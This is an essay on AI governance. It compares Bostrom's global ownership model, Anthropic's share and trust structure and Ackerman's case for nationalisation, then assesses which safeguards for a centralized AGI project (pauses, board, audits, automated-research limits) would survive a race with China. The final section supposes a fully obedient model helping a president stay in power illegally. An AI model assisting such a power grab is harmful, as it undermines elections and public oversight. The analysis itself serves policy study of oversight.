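Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world. A US national project would give shares only to Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share in the national project, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares.

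That difference is small, and it measures money better than control. Bostrom's example includes three types of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. A few people could then make the decisions even if the profits were spread around the world.

A company's veto is much weaker if a competitor will do the work instead, as OpenAI did after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The veto is strongest when there is only one leading company, but then the people who run that company have enormous power. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better. Two vetoes also offer no protection if the president and the chief executive want the same thing.

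### Anthropic as a test of shared ownership

Anthropic's arrangements before its share offering in November show that a company can be open to public investors while giving them very little control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes a structure that gives public shareholders almost no say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote.

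The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their voting majority. They lose control only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, so as few as three people could keep the majority. The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow changes to it.

This fits one half of Bostrom's model well. Members of the public can buy shares and receive part of the gains from AI. The company can refuse the government without fearing that shareholders will overrule its founders, and investors can't easily force faster releases. But owning shares gives foreigners and ordinary Americans almost no influence over what Anthropic builds. Bostrom allows for special founders' shares, but ideally he would spread both votes and profits widely.

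The trust and the founders can check each other to some extent, since the trust chooses most of the directors and the founders control most shareholder votes. Power is more divided than in a company with one controlling founder, but much less than in a democracy, and the public can't vote out a trustee or founder who uses AI badly.

### Ackerman's case for public ownership

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) focuses on that lack of public control. Ackerman calls ownership of AI a question of sovereignty, meaning who has the final authority in a country, and wants the public to take over the companies without paying for them. He wrote the piece after readers mistook an earlier column for a call to bail out the AI companies' owners. He rejects the model France used in the 1980s, when it paid large sums to the owners of industries it nationalised.

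Ackerman supports his case with the labs' own warnings. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman finds it nihilistic to believe that and keep building AI. He also complains that outsiders can't tell whether such forecasts are honest or meant to make the companies look valuable. If they are honest, it is hard to justify letting a few executives decide whether to take the risk. Bostrom's model addresses only part of this problem, because people without savings can't buy a vote.

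Ackerman hopes to use the Defense Production Act, but an open takeover would almost certainly need a new law and compensation for the owners.

He also fears the security state and objects to AI companies embedding themselves in it, but nationalisation would give their technology to the government that commands the armed forces and spy agencies. Voters could replace that government, which they can't do to a chief executive, but only if elections stayed fair, and a coup would aim to prevent fair elections. Public ownership would answer his worry about oligarchs only if Congress, the courts and independent overseers could restrain the officials who ran the labs.

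### Which safeguards would survive a race?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven sets of safeguards for a government project. They would not all be equally inconvenient to a government that feared losing to China:

| Safeguard | What it would do | How a government in a race might treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Warn leaders about dangerous abilities and protect staff who dissent | Keep the warnings but weaken the protections |
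| Pauses | Let staff stop training and require proof of safety before it continues | Drop or shorten them |
| Independent board | Let civilian experts block risky steps | Weaken it or appoint allies |
| Audits and risk estimates | Check whether staff follow the rules and estimate the danger | Keep them but limit who sees the results |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises | Keep it, since it would help in a race |
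| Verification project | Find ways to check compliance with a treaty | Leave it short of money |
| Limits on automated research | Restrict what AI may do to speed up AI research | Relax them |

The last column is a judgement about incentives. Some of the safeguards would help a government race as well as keep it safe. For example, a president who feared China would want a fast emergency reporting system even without its safety benefits. The paper's model for this safeguard is an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year.

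The pauses are the most vulnerable because they directly delay the work. Any member of the technical staff could briefly stop a training run if they suspected serious danger, much as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and eventually from the board. The technical team would also have to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) before and after the main training, before staff use the model internally, and whenever the model gets access to more systems.

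If each of those four checkpoints took three weeks, one model would lose 12 weeks, about 40% of the seven-month lead that jhallard credited to American labs. Other work could continue during some of that time, so the actual loss might be smaller. But the paper concedes that nobody may be able to produce a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that had promised to beat China would probably lower the standard of proof rather than accept an indefinite pause.

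The board is meant to prevent this. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid the largest training runs and the riskiest uses of models inside the project, and the most serious decisions would need more than a simple majority. The closest American precedent is probably the commission that licenses nuclear power stations. The board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities is weaker, because the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. Officials in a race would have a reason to prefer a board like that, because it could not block a training run.

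They could also change the board's members. If a five-person board needed four votes to approve a model, two sceptics could block it, but a president could get the model approved by replacing one of them with an ally. Fixed terms, Senate confirmation and limits on how many members belong to one party would make this harder. A wide choice of candidates would too, but few people understand both AI and safety regulation, and the project would already employ many of them.

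Officials would face similar pressure to remove limits on automated research. An AI that does AI research could increase a country's lead more than any other tool, and officials who suspected that China had removed its own limits would have a strong argument for doing the same.

A government that ran every American lab could hold them all to the same standard for pausing, which is one advantage of a single project. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy, as the paper describes it, lets the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer is overtaking it. But officials might find competition with China a more persuasive reason to relax a shared standard than commercial rivalry was.

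The safeguards also deal with accidents better than with coups. The paper treats the concentration of power as largely beyond its scope and confines the board to technical safety, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. A model that obeyed the president perfectly might pass every safety check and still help him stay in office illegally. The geopolitics division would prepare for an internal power grab, but it would be poorly placed to stop one attempted by the people it reports to. Congress could require that courts, legislators and independent auditors also receive copies of the strongest models, but then more people would have access to the weights and spies would have more ways to steal them.
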